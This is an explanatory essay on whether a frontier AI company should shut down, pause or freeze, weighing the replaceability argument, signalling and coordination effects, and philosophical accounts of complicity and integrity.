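# What a developer achieves by declining to build frontier AI: signals, norms, coordination and integrity

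## What it means for a developer to decline to build

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. Suppose one such company, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, announces that it is closing. It has money and customers, but its directors have concluded that the product could lead to human extinction, that nobody knows how to make it safe, and that they do not want to be responsible for building it. Its rivals continue to train models, and some of them start hiring its engineers.

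Some people who worry about AI risk want a company to do this. The usual reply is that it would achieve almost nothing, since someone else would build the same thing a little later. That may well be right about the technology, but closing would also be a public act, and governments, competitors, employees and voters might react to it. People can also have reasons to stay out of a project that will go ahead without them.

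### Ways of declining

Abstention means a developer's decision not to build frontier models. Founders can abstain by never starting a company they could have raised the money for. An existing company can shut down, or it can leave the frontier and use its remaining resources for safety research with older models or models that other companies let it study. These options differ a good deal in what the developer gives up and how visible the decision is. Founders who never start give up potential profits, and hardly anyone notices. A company that closes at its peak publicly gives up a working business. One that turns to safety research keeps some of its staff and influence for as long as the money lasts.

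A pause is a temporary halt or delay in training or release, after which building resumes. For example, Anthropic decided to push the early training of its next model from November 2026 to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can also finish a model and then keep it off the market. OpenAI did this in September 2026 when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

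Pausing and withholding a model both differ from abstention and give only partial evidence about it. A pause can show whether rivals slow down or press ahead when one of them holds back for some weeks, and how investors and officials judge it. But because everyone expects the company to return, a pause cannot show what happens when a company gives up its place for good. A withheld model is even weaker evidence about how abstention affects the pace of the technology, because the capability already exists and its owner may keep using it internally.

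A promise to stop is further still from declining to build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unless that belief changes, the company keeps building, and outsiders can't easily check whether it would keep its word.

### The replaceability argument

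The replaceability argument is that one actor's refusal changes little because others will do the same work. Much of its present form comes from a debate about careers. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagined a graduate, Sophie, who could take a charity job and save ten lives a week. Such jobs are competitive, so if she turns it down, the charity will hire someone almost as good, who saves nine. By taking the job, she therefore saves one extra life a week. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harmful work. If Sophie refuses a job as a petrochemical engineer, another engineer takes it, and the company emits about as much carbon dioxide as it would have with her, or possibly more, since her replacement is less likely to care.

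Put in terms of an AI company, the argument goes like this:

1. What a decision achieves is the difference between the world that follows it and the world that would have existed otherwise.
2. When a frontier developer stops, the demand for its product remains. So do the investors, the chips and most of the researchers.
3. Several rivals can build models of roughly the same ability, and they have every commercial reason to take over the customers.
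4. Most of the missing work therefore gets done anyway, perhaps somewhat later.
5. The refusal changes the pace of AI, and the risk from it, by only a small part of what the company was contributing.

People who favour staying in the race often also argue that the companies that fill the gap will be less careful, so the refusal makes matters worse. Anthropic reasons this way in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules for training and release. The company warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, this collective-action problem was Anthropic's main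 justification for substantially changing the policy in February 2026.

The simplest arithmetic needs two quantities. Let *C* be what the company was contributing to AI capabilities, and let *r* be the share of that work which rivals replace. The direct effect of abstention, meaning the change that comes from the missing work itself after others have filled part of the gap, is then

direct effect = (1 − *r*) × *C*.

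If rivals replace 90% of the missing work, the direct effect is a loss of 10% of what the developer contributed. For example, if one of five equally productive companies closes, the field loses 2% of its output, instead of the 20% it would lose if rivals replaced none of the work.

The effect on risk also depends on how dangerous a unit of work is at a rival compared with the same unit at the company that left, since the rival's work may be more dangerous. If *k* is that ratio, the share of the company's own risk that disappears is 1 − *rk*. When rivals replace 90% of the work (*r* = 0.9) and are exactly as careful (*k* = 1), a tenth of the risk goes. If they are 20% more dangerous per unit of work, the share is 1 − 1.08, or −0.08, which means the closure has added risk. The break-even point is *k* = 1/*r*, here about 1.11. So when replacement is nearly complete, a modest difference in care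 can determine whether the direct effect is good or bad. This is a problem because no benchmark measures *k*, and a company that wants to stay has a motive to think its rivals reckless.

The 90% is an illustration, and the true figure could be far from it. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that did much to spread the replaceability argument but later backed away from its cruder uses. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes given a "misleadingly simple view". The argument shows that a person's real impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and even half of a great harm is a great harm, especially when the stakes are extinction. If a company's work added one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, and rivals would add 90% of that risk anyway, the remaining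 tenth of a point would still equal eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

Replacement also has knock-on effects. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the "Simple Analysis", which compares a worker only with the person who would take the job instead. That person leaves another post, someone else fills it, and so on, and each move has consequences. A rival that takes over a closed company's customers must also find engineers and chips, and the work they would otherwise have done is delayed or passes to others. But the closed company's own engineers and chips come onto the market, which makes the gap easier to fill. The careers analogy is also loose, because an employer with a vacancy wants one person to fill it, whereas nothing fixes the number of frontier developers or the total amount of work they do.

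### The industry in December 2026

How soon others could fill a gap depends on how far behind they are. In late November 2026 Anthropic had the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 points on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index of many tests. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Leads have been short on a separate index kept by the research group Epoch AI, where the top place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and the median model held it for about seven weeks, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reported in July. Amodei estimates, in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, that the leading US companies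 are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the major Chinese ones.

Estimates of how far China trails the US in AI depend on the measure used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose parameters anyone can download with proprietary ones, measuring how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that in July the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware,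 the gap may now widen to about nine months because the US government has tightened access to rented chips and American companies have made distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder.

These gaps give a rough ceiling on the delay that one company's exit could cause directly. If the leader closed and the others kept their pace, the runner-up would reach the leader's present level within a few months. The exit of a company in third place would cause no delay. This ceiling holds only if followers do not rely on the leader, and to some extent they probably do. Many observers believe that Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of those labs deny it. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". The more followers copy the leader, the more its exit would slow them, so the delay could exceed the gap.

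### What the sum leaves out

In the formula, rivals fill the gap and nobody's conduct otherwise changes. But if a company announced that it was closing because its product may kill people, others would very likely change their conduct in further ways. The indirect effect of abstention is the change caused by how governments, rivals, workers and the public respond to the refusal.

The indirect effect need not be large to outweigh the direct effect. In the earlier example of five equal companies, one closes and the field loses 2% of its output. If the closure prompted a law or greater caution that slowed the remaining four by 5%, the field would lose a further 4.9% of its original output, more than twice the direct effect. If the four instead sped up by 5% to take the vacant lead, output would end about 3% higher than before the closure. The replacement rate doesn't predict which of these would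 happen.

Such responses could come about in three ways. One is by making the developer's warnings more credible. When a company sells a product it calls dangerous, people may suspect that the warning is advertising or an attempt to get rules that hurt its competitors. Giving up the business is a costly signal, an act that conveys sincerity because a company that did not mean it would be unwilling to bear the loss. Officials might believe a warning that came with such a sacrifice, though they might also take it for a failing firm's excuse.

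Declining to build can also influence norms, the shared sense among engineers, investors and managers of what a decent company does. 80,000 Hours noted that doing something harmful can encourage others to do the same. By the same logic, a prominent refusal may make it easier for other developers to refuse.

Declining to build also affects coordination. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' dilemma in 2026: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any lab that slows alone risks losing. A company that stops shows that stopping is possible and leaves the others with one fewer competitor to fear. But it also gives up its bargaining power, because once it has closed, it has no further restraint to offer in exchange for anyone else's.

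All this must be weighed against forgone influence, the good a developer could have done at the frontier but cannot do after leaving. In its policy, Anthropic expects responsible developers that pause alone to lose their ability to do safety research. The formula for the direct effect also omits this loss.

Another objection to building does not depend on its effects. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who is offered a job in a chemical weapons factory and knows that if he declines, someone more zealous will take it and produce more weapons. By the arithmetic above, George should accept. Williams thought George had a strong ethical reason to refuse, and MacAskill, who defends taking many controversial jobs, is willing to concede this case. 80,000 Hours gave a blunter example, that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. Both examples rest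 on complicity, which is moral responsibility for taking part in a wrong even when one's part makes no difference to the outcome. Evidence that rivals would replace all the missing work does not weaken this objection, but the objection would fail if building frontier AI were not wrong in the first place. A company that closed for this reason alone could not claim to have made anyone safer.

### Four positions

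People who have thought about the choice hold four main views. Some think a frontier developer should shut down or leave the frontier because doing so would change what governments and rivals do. Others think nobody should help build something that may kill everyone, whatever the rest of the industry does. Amodei and those who agree with him think a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier, where it can develop safeguards and get its rivals to adopt them. A fourth group thinks developers should slow down or stop if the others do too, since none of them could bear the consequences of doing it alone. This is close to the view of the more than 1,200 AI company employees whose petition Axios reported.

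## The case that abstaining changes what others do

Michael Dickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, argues that any one of the frontier developers should close and tell the world that it did so because its product might kill everyone. Dickens writes about AI risk and posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, which host much of the debate on the subject. He answers the replaceability argument by saying that governments and rivals would change their behavior if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed for this reason.

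He writes that a shutdown would "probably not" get companies to slow down together or lead directly to sane regulation. But he thinks it has a better chance than the current strategy, which he describes as racing ahead with "a dash of safety research on the side". The companies say that competition stops them from slowing down, and he sees no reason why this would change later. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes and criticises a similar statement that Anthropic made earlier that month. The company thought that slowing down "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, but that without global coordination companies and governments would have to make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure.

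This comparison does not quite settle what a company's board should do, because if one company closes, the others keep racing. The world still has most of whatever chance it had that racing turns out well, but it loses the departing company's contribution to that chance, including its safety research and its influence. The board has to ask whether the reaction to a shutdown would be worth more than that contribution. Dickens thinks it would, and much of his case rests on his belief that the companies' safety research does little to reduce the risk of AI taking over. Someone who expects one careful company's research to be decisive could accept everything he says about signals and still want the company to stay.

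### The signal to governments

Companies that warn of disaster and keep building have trouble getting people to believe them. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies* (2026), compared Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI to an imaginary report in which Ford worries that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, but says it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. A company that closed would no longer invite this comparison. For its closure to change policy, though, several things would have to happen in turn:

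1. The company closes and says that it did so because AI could cause human extinction.
2. Officials and voters notice.
3. They believe that this was the real reason.
4. They conclude that the company is right about the danger.
5. Governments restrain the developers that remain.

The second step depends on which company closes. David T, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the message would reach the average person or policymaker only if OpenAI or Anthropic closed. If any other developer did, he expected people to see the closure as a loss-making firm's elaborate excuse as the AI bubble burst or, if the firm was European or Chinese, as proof that too much caution makes a company uncompetitive. This narrows Dickens's proposal, since Dickens says any frontier company would do. It also means that the companies whose exit would be most noticeable have the most to lose by closing.

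Even a famous company could have its motives misread. In the LessWrong discussion of *A frontier AI company should shut down*, one commenter expected many people to say that the company was making excuses because it "couldn't win the race". Another worried that Anthropic had already missed its chance, because its conflict with the White House would make shutting down look like surrender. Someone replied that a couple of quiet months would mostly solve that problem, but the original commenter put moderate odds on the conflict continuing.

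A company can weaken this objection by pausing when it has the best model and investors are still eager to fund it, because the pause is then much harder to dismiss as an excuse for failure. *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (2026), a piece of fiction written as a news report, imagines Anthropic pausing after its revenue has grown from $1 billion to $19 billion in little over a year. Commercial trouble can't explain the decision, so the narrator looks for an explanation in the founders' old disagreements with OpenAI about safety. Real reporters might be less charitable, but they would still have to explain why a company had given up so much money.

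The fourth step looks weakest, because a costly signal can show that the directors are sincere but not that they are right. One LessWrong commenter predicted that the people who considered the company deluded would be numerous enough "to start a dozen more frontier ai companies" if there was a gap in the market. Another pointed out that hundreds of AI experts had already signed statements about the risk of extinction without making it a major subject of public debate. This commenter expected serious people to treat a very costly safety measure as a sign of madness. Many of those experts had no AI company to protect, so doubts about sincerity can't be the only reason governments have done so little.

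A shutdown would add the judgment of people who have seen the technology from inside and had strong reasons to reach the opposite conclusion. That is real evidence, but an official would weigh it against the judgment of the other companies' directors, who have seen much the same things and are still building. A shutdown would probably persuade more people if it came soon after a visible sign of danger, as another commenter suggested, because officials would then have their own reason to think the company might be right.

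### The effect on rivals' staff and investors

Dickens also expects a shutdown to make other companies take safety more seriously. He says little about how, but the most likely route is through their employees. Engineers at a rival see respected colleagues give up fortunes because they consider the work too dangerous. Some start to doubt that a decent person should be doing it, and they resign or demand more caution. Researchers this good are scarce, so their employer has to make some concessions, which makes it easier for staff at the next company to ask for the same.

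The weakest step in the argument is the reaction of those engineers, who might well side against the company that closed. JoshYou, another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected an intense backlash that would turn technology executives, AI researchers and pro-business politicians against AI safety. He pointed to OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which in his view damaged the industry's opinion of AI safety for about a year. A shutdown would be a far bigger event, and Ozzie Gooen, in the same thread, guessed that it might cost investors and employees a trillion dollars.

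The Altman affair is an imperfect comparison. OpenAI's board explained so little that outsiders could not tell whether safety had anything to do with its decision, whereas a company following Dickens's proposal would open by stating its reasons. Boards also dismiss chief executives fairly often. But the affair does show that employees have influence, since many of OpenAI's staff successfully pressed for the company to re-form under Altman. The commenter huw took this as proof that workers in AI companies have power and suggested that they unionise, since a company can close more easily if it has a strike to blame. However, the employees in 2023 used their power to keep their company going, and the norms argument works only if employees at rival companies want their companies to stop.

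Rivals may also employ fewer sympathetic people than the argument needs. The company most likely to close over safety is the one that has attracted the staff who worry most about it. Once it closes, the remaining companies have leaders and employees who were, on average, less worried to begin with. If the departing researchers then refused to work on AI capabilities anywhere, that alone could slow the field, as one LessWrong commenter argued. If they joined the remaining companies, they would help make up for the work lost in the closure, but they would also bring their concerns about safety.

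A rival company could even use the shutdown to promote itself. One LessWrong commenter imagined the chief executive of "EvilAI" announcing the next day that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that investors should put their money into EvilAI because it had a new technique for doing the work safely. The executive would be using the refuser's warning as evidence that the technology was valuable. This pitch works better on investors than on governments, because investors can profit from a dangerous product while other people bear most of the risk.

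### The message that coordination is possible

According to Dickens, at least three AI companies have said that they might prefer to slow down but that others would then plough ahead recklessly. If one of them stopped anyway, he thinks, the rest would get a "hard-to-ignore message that coordination might be possible". Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be:

1. Several companies would slow down if they expected the others to do the same.
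2. Each doubts that the others mean it.
3. One company stops, which proves that it did mean it.
4. The remaining companies become more confident in one another.
5. They agree to slow down, or begin to match each other's restraint.

The move from the third step to the fourth is hard to defend. When a company leaves, its rivals learn a lot about that company but very little about the ones still competing. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI would not have much more reason to trust Google. A LessWrong commenter asked why the company shut down unilaterally if coordination is possible. An observer could reasonably conclude that it had tried to reach an agreement and given up.

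Another commenter replied that one company's sacrifice could create a Schelling point, an option people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Each company can interpret "slow down somewhat" to suit itself, but "stop, as they did" is clear, and everyone would know that everyone else had seen the company stop. This could help companies that already want to stop and need something definite to agree on. It would do little for companies that say they would like to slow down but don't mean it, a description one commenter thought fit all of them.

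If one company shut down, executives elsewhere who say they have no choice but to continue would at least face the awkward question of why they couldn't stop too. They could answer that they had always thought stopping was possible but pointless, and if nobody followed the first company, they could cite its shutdown as a new example of this.

Some people who want all frontier development to stop don't expect the companies to arrange it. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if OpenAI shut down, another company or nation "would destroy the world in its stead". They want governments to agree on a global halt and advise policymakers to reject any plan that needs the consent of AI executives. They are as pessimistic about the direct effect of one company's exit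 as people who defend staying in the race. But a global halt needs governments that believe in the danger, and Dickens hopes a shutdown would help convince them. The two positions are compatible if the shutdown is a way to persuade governments to act and not a substitute for government action.

One commenter on *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, an older LessWrong discussion, was more hopeful about the direct effect. He thought that if those three companies all closed, there might be nobody to replace them, and the business world could take a few decades longer to develop AI as capable as people. He called this a strong view weakly held. His view is less plausible now that Chinese developers trail the leaders by months.

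### Whether a company could close

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that Altman could shut OpenAI down even if he wanted to. They write that the company and its investor Microsoft would resist, and might well replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. People who raise this objection usually say that investors would sue. Dickens believes that Anthropic could legally close because it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. He is less sure about OpenAI. But his main reply is that fear of a lawsuit is not a serious moral excuse for a company to continue if it thinks it may be about to kill everyone.

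That is a fair judgment of the directors, but other people could still continue the work. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion asked what would happen if shareholders refused, another company mounted a takeover, or competitors took on the staff and acquired the intellectual property. One expected the US government to demand the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), the chips and the research on national security grounds, and pass them to whoever had the best political connections. Another put the chance of this at about even, and doubted that officials could assemble an organisation as good at AI development as the one that had closed. If the government handed everything to a rival, the shutdown might speed that rival up. A company that wanted to avoid this would have to settle what happens to its models before announcing the shutdown.

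Another suggestion was that a company planning to go public should first amend its governance rules to give itself the right to shut down. This would be much easier than persuading new shareholders afterwards.

Nobody in the discussion could name a company that had closed for a comparable reason. Someone asked whether any tobacco company had shut down once everyone knew that smoking was harmful. Another participant asked language models, and the nearest case they found was the clothing company Patagonia, which transferred nonvoting stock in 2022 to a non-profit that funds climate work but kept selling clothes. Asking language models is not a thorough search, but if there is no precedent, the closure would be even more startling, and predictions about how governments would respond, hopeful or gloomy, are mostly guesswork. Dickens himself sees a minimal chance that any company will do it under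 present circumstances.

### Leaving the race without closing

As an alternative, Dickens suggests that the company could spend its whole budget on continuing its safety research and on global coordination until the money runs out. In response to the objection that safety research needs frontier models, he says that much of it does not, that researchers can study existing models, and that the company could negotiate access to its competitors' latest ones. That access depends on the goodwill of companies that it has just accused of endangering everyone.

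Several commenters preferred a freeze, in which the company trains no new frontier models but keeps selling the ones it has. Aleksei Khvostov, on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought this would preserve the company's capacity for safety work, anger investors and employees less, and be harder to mistake for financial failure. He asked whether the aim was "an exit from the company, or an exit from the race". If the aim is to leave the race, a freeze achieves most of what a shutdown would, and the company still exists to explain its decision.

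A freeze may cost a company little at first, but it becomes expensive because models rarely keep the lead for long. Customers would soon have better ones to choose from, and the company's income would probably fall. Observers could see it accept those losses month after month, but it could end the freeze whenever they began to hurt, so its promise is less convincing than a closure that is hard to reverse. The terms of the freeze matter too. One LessWrong commenter proposed that Anthropic declare its current series the last that it trains from scratch and only refine those models from then on, but conceded that pushing harder on the later stages of training might make worrying behaviour worse.

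### Closing now or later

Dickens cites earlier discussions of deliberate exit, including Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), which sets out a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma. The plan can end in three ways. Magma's AI systems may become able to take over from its human researchers, including those who work on safety. The leading developers may agree on a long pause. Or Magma may "self-destruct", meaning it willingly lets its competitors overtake it. Clymer nevertheless advises Magma to scale up aggressively at first, until its AI meaningfully speeds up AI research.

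Scaling first keeps the other two outcomes possible. A developer that leaves today will not have advanced AI to help with safety research and will lose its bargaining power over a pause. On this reasoning, self-destruction makes sense once Magma can neither keep up safely nor get its competitors to stop.

Dickens has three questions for anyone who thinks a company should shut down under some circumstances but not yet: what are the circumstances, how will anyone know they have arrived, and why should we expect the company to follow through? The third is the hardest for a plan like Magma's, because by the time the company ought to leave, it will have more investors to answer to and more employees whose wealth depends on its shares. If it waits until it can't keep up, it will also be leaving when people are most likely to say that it had lost.

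## The case from integrity and complicity

Dickens's argument depends on other people reacting to a shutdown, but some people think a developer should stop even if nobody reacts. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether it is wrong to take part in a harm that will happen anyway, usually with weapons research as their example. They have offered several reasons for refusing, and some apply to an AI company much better than others.

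### George the chemist

George, the chemist whose refusal would hand the work to someone more zealous, comes from *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). In it, Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that leads to the most well-being, and Bernard Williams attacks it. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children suffer from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he says that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides, and that he wants George partly because the more zealous candidate alarms him.

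A utilitarian should tell George to accept, since his family gains and the research goes more slowly. Williams, who disagreed, traced this advice to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, on which people are as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. If George refuses, knowing that this will lead to a worse outcome, the doctrine makes him responsible for that outcome, even though it comes about through another chemist's choices. The doctrine follows from judging acts only by their outcomes, because an outcome is equally bad whoever brings it about. Anthropic reasons in a similar way when it counts its rivals' carelessness as a drawback of pausing.

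In a second example, Jim wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, so he was not claiming that people must never do harm themselves. He denied only that comparing the outcomes settles either case. If Jim declines, Pedro still chooses to fire, and a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. A rival that cut its safety testing after a careful company left would likewise be making its own decision.

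Williams's main objection concerns integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of his. Utilitarianism requires him to set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce the most utility, as if it were one preference among many. Williams called this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity", because it cuts a person off from the convictions he acts on. Venkatesh's *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* defends utilitarianism against this objection and two others from the same essay.

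The integrity objection is awkward to apply to AI because what integrity requires depends on a person's commitments. George opposed chemical weapons before anyone offered him a job. An executive whose deepest commitment is to steer a dangerous technology safely would keep her integrity by staying, and on Williams's account it would be odd to tell her to leave because a calculation favoured it. So the objection can justify refusal by a researcher who already believes the work is wrong, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe that.

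### Bandits and beans

Jonathan Glover discussed the older chemist's excuse in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). He pointed out that people use the phrase to make several different claims, some of them much easier to refute than others.

A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits are hungry again but have moral doubts. They notice that each plate holds 100 beans and that nobody can tell the difference a single bean makes to a meal, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The plates are all empty, as before, but no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone. They leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the English wording quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

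Glover thought the bandits had gone wrong by counting a harm too small to notice as zero. He proposed a principle of divisibility: where harm is a matter of degree, each contribution counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. If losing 100 beans means losing a lunch, then taking one bean does a hundredth of that harm. Each bandit does this to 100 people, so his total is

100 × 1/100 = 1 lunch,

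which is what he stole the week before.

The same reasoning applies to small risks. Suppose that a developer's work, after allowing for what rivals would have done instead, adds one in a million to each person's chance of dying. Nobody could detect this change in their own risk, but across eight billion people it comes to 8,000 expected deaths. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes on Glover, includes a student objection that one person's share of a harm is often tiny even when added up across everyone affected. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the air pollution, so assigning each driver a share of the harm does not show that any driver has done wrong. This is a reasonable defence for a driver but not for a frontier developer, because there are too few frontier developers for their shares to be small.

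Elections work differently. If a candidate wins by a thousand votes, the result would have been the same without any one supporter's vote, so that vote did not contribute a thousandth of the victory in any useful sense. Glover called this an absolute threshold, and divisibility does not apply to it. But people often don't know whether they are near a threshold. Kagan (2011) examined cases in which a group does harm although no single member's act seems to matter, and argued that some act must tip the balance. If one act in a hundred does so and harms a hundred people, each person who acts should expect to harm one person on average. This could apply to AI if the danger begins at some level of capability that nobody can identify in advance, because a developer's next model might be the one that reaches it.

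The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is harder to answer when the substitute would do all of the same harm. If one bandit stays at home, every villager keeps a bean. If a reserve bandit takes his place, the villagers still lose everything, so no fraction of the harm can be assigned to his choice. George is in the same position or a worse one, since his replacement is more zealous. An AI company is somewhere in between, because rivals would do only part of its work. Under the divisibility principle, the company should count the part they would leave undone, however thinly the harm is spread, but the principle doesn't answer the excuse for the rest.

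Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thought that asking what would happen if everyone did the same was less helpful than it looks. The full question is what would happen if every scientist took weapons work when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as for one scientist. If the test ignores what other people are going to do, it can give disastrous advice. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and be destroyed because it was the only one that disarmed.

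Glover relied more on side effects. A chemist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful research, and his refusal may lower the standing of such work among his colleagues. He can also campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. If he took the job and deliberately worked slowly, the habit of deceit might spread to the rest of his life. Glover thought such effects usually give good reasons to refuse, but not always. For an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, they might favour taking the job. Because Glover judged acts by their consequences, he had to accept this, so his essay offers no general rule against work that somebody else would do.

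### Harming people together

Derek Parfit wrote a more disturbing version of the bandits example, in which a thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each attached to an instrument of torture. In one case, each torturer turns up a single victim's pain, a little at a time, until it is unbearable. In the other, as the New Statesman recounts, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every instrument. The victims suffer just as much, though none of these "Harmless Torturers" makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

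The example comes from Parfit's discussion of "mistakes in moral mathematics" in *Reasons and Persons*. According to McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, one of Parfit's concerns there was whether imperceptible harms and benefits can exist. Parfit also argued that, even if they can't, an act that harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

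This helps with substitution, as another of his examples shows. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference by himself, so if making a difference were all that mattered, neither would have harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit said that they harmed him together. He took such a group to be the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

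Suppose that five companies are building dangerous AI, and that the world is safe only if all five stop. Together they impose the risk, and each can be acting wrongly by being one of them, even if the other four would take over all its work. But imagine a torturer who presses the button once because he knows that his replacement would press it twice. He is part of the group, but the victims are better off with him in it. It is hard to see why Parfit, who cared about how things go for the victims, should condemn him. A company that is truly more careful than its replacements could defend itself in the same way, so its carefulness matters here as much as it did in calculating the effects of replacement.

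### Taking part

In his 2000 book *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for a harm if they intentionally take part in the collective act that causes it, even if their own part makes no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that a single crew could have turned back without changing what happened to the city. Kutz still held the crews accountable, because each airman meant to do his part in the raid.

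This account applies well to an employee. An engineer who works on a training run intends to help produce the model, so she shares responsibility for it even if the company could have replaced her in a week. The account applies less well to a company, because OpenAI and Google are competitors with no joint plan, unlike the crews over Dresden. Kutz thought that harms without a shared plan, such as pollution, were harder to explain. A developer is plainly responsible for what its own model does, but holding it responsible for the danger created by the whole industry requires something closer to Parfit's argument.

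Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise* treats complicity as a matter of degree. Complicity is more serious when the wrong is graver or the contribution more important. It also depends on how freely and knowingly people contribute, and whether they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin think complicity can sometimes be right. They discuss the camps that sheltered Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where some organisers of the killing held power. Aid agencies had to choose between staying, which helped these men, and leaving, which abandoned the refugees.

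A frontier developer does badly on most of these measures. Its contribution is central, its directors know about the danger (they publish warnings about it), and nobody forces them to continue. In its favour, no developer wants people to die. An employee who works only on safety has a better case than the company as a whole, because she contributes less to the danger and may reduce it, though her work may also help the company sell its models. We can use these measures to judge how much justification someone needs for taking part, but to judge whether a particular justification is good enough, we still have to ask what staying achieves.

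### What a refusal expresses

Some reasons for refusing concern what the act stands for. In his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, Robert Nozick used the term symbolic utility for the value an act has because of what it represents, apart from anything it causes. He thought a rational person could weigh this value alongside the expected consequences. A company might see closing as standing up for human life, and count that in favour of closing even if the public misunderstood. A costly signal, by contrast, achieves nothing unless somebody receives and believes it.

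The symbolic value of declining to build frontier AI might decide a close case. It is much harder to accept as a reason to decline if staying at the frontier would make extinction even slightly less likely, since few people would think a symbol was worth the lives lost.

Thomas Hill's 1979 article *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* gives a more modest account, in which people who protest against an evil they can't stop may be dissociating themselves from it. This reason applies mainly to people who would otherwise count among the wrongdoers. Unlike physicists who never joined the Manhattan Project, Joseph Rotblat had something to dissociate himself from when he resigned from it. Hill's account also explains why warnings seem inadequate when they come from a company that is still training models, since a company can't very well dissociate itself from something it is still doing.

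### Clean hands

People who defend staying often reply that the refuser cares more about having clean hands than about the people at risk. Glover made this objection to what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that lies might come into the world and even dominate it, but not with his help. Glover answered with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An old woman is in a lake of fire. Her one good deed in life was giving an onion to a beggar, and her guardian angel holds out that onion to pull her to safety. When other sinners grab hold to escape too, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

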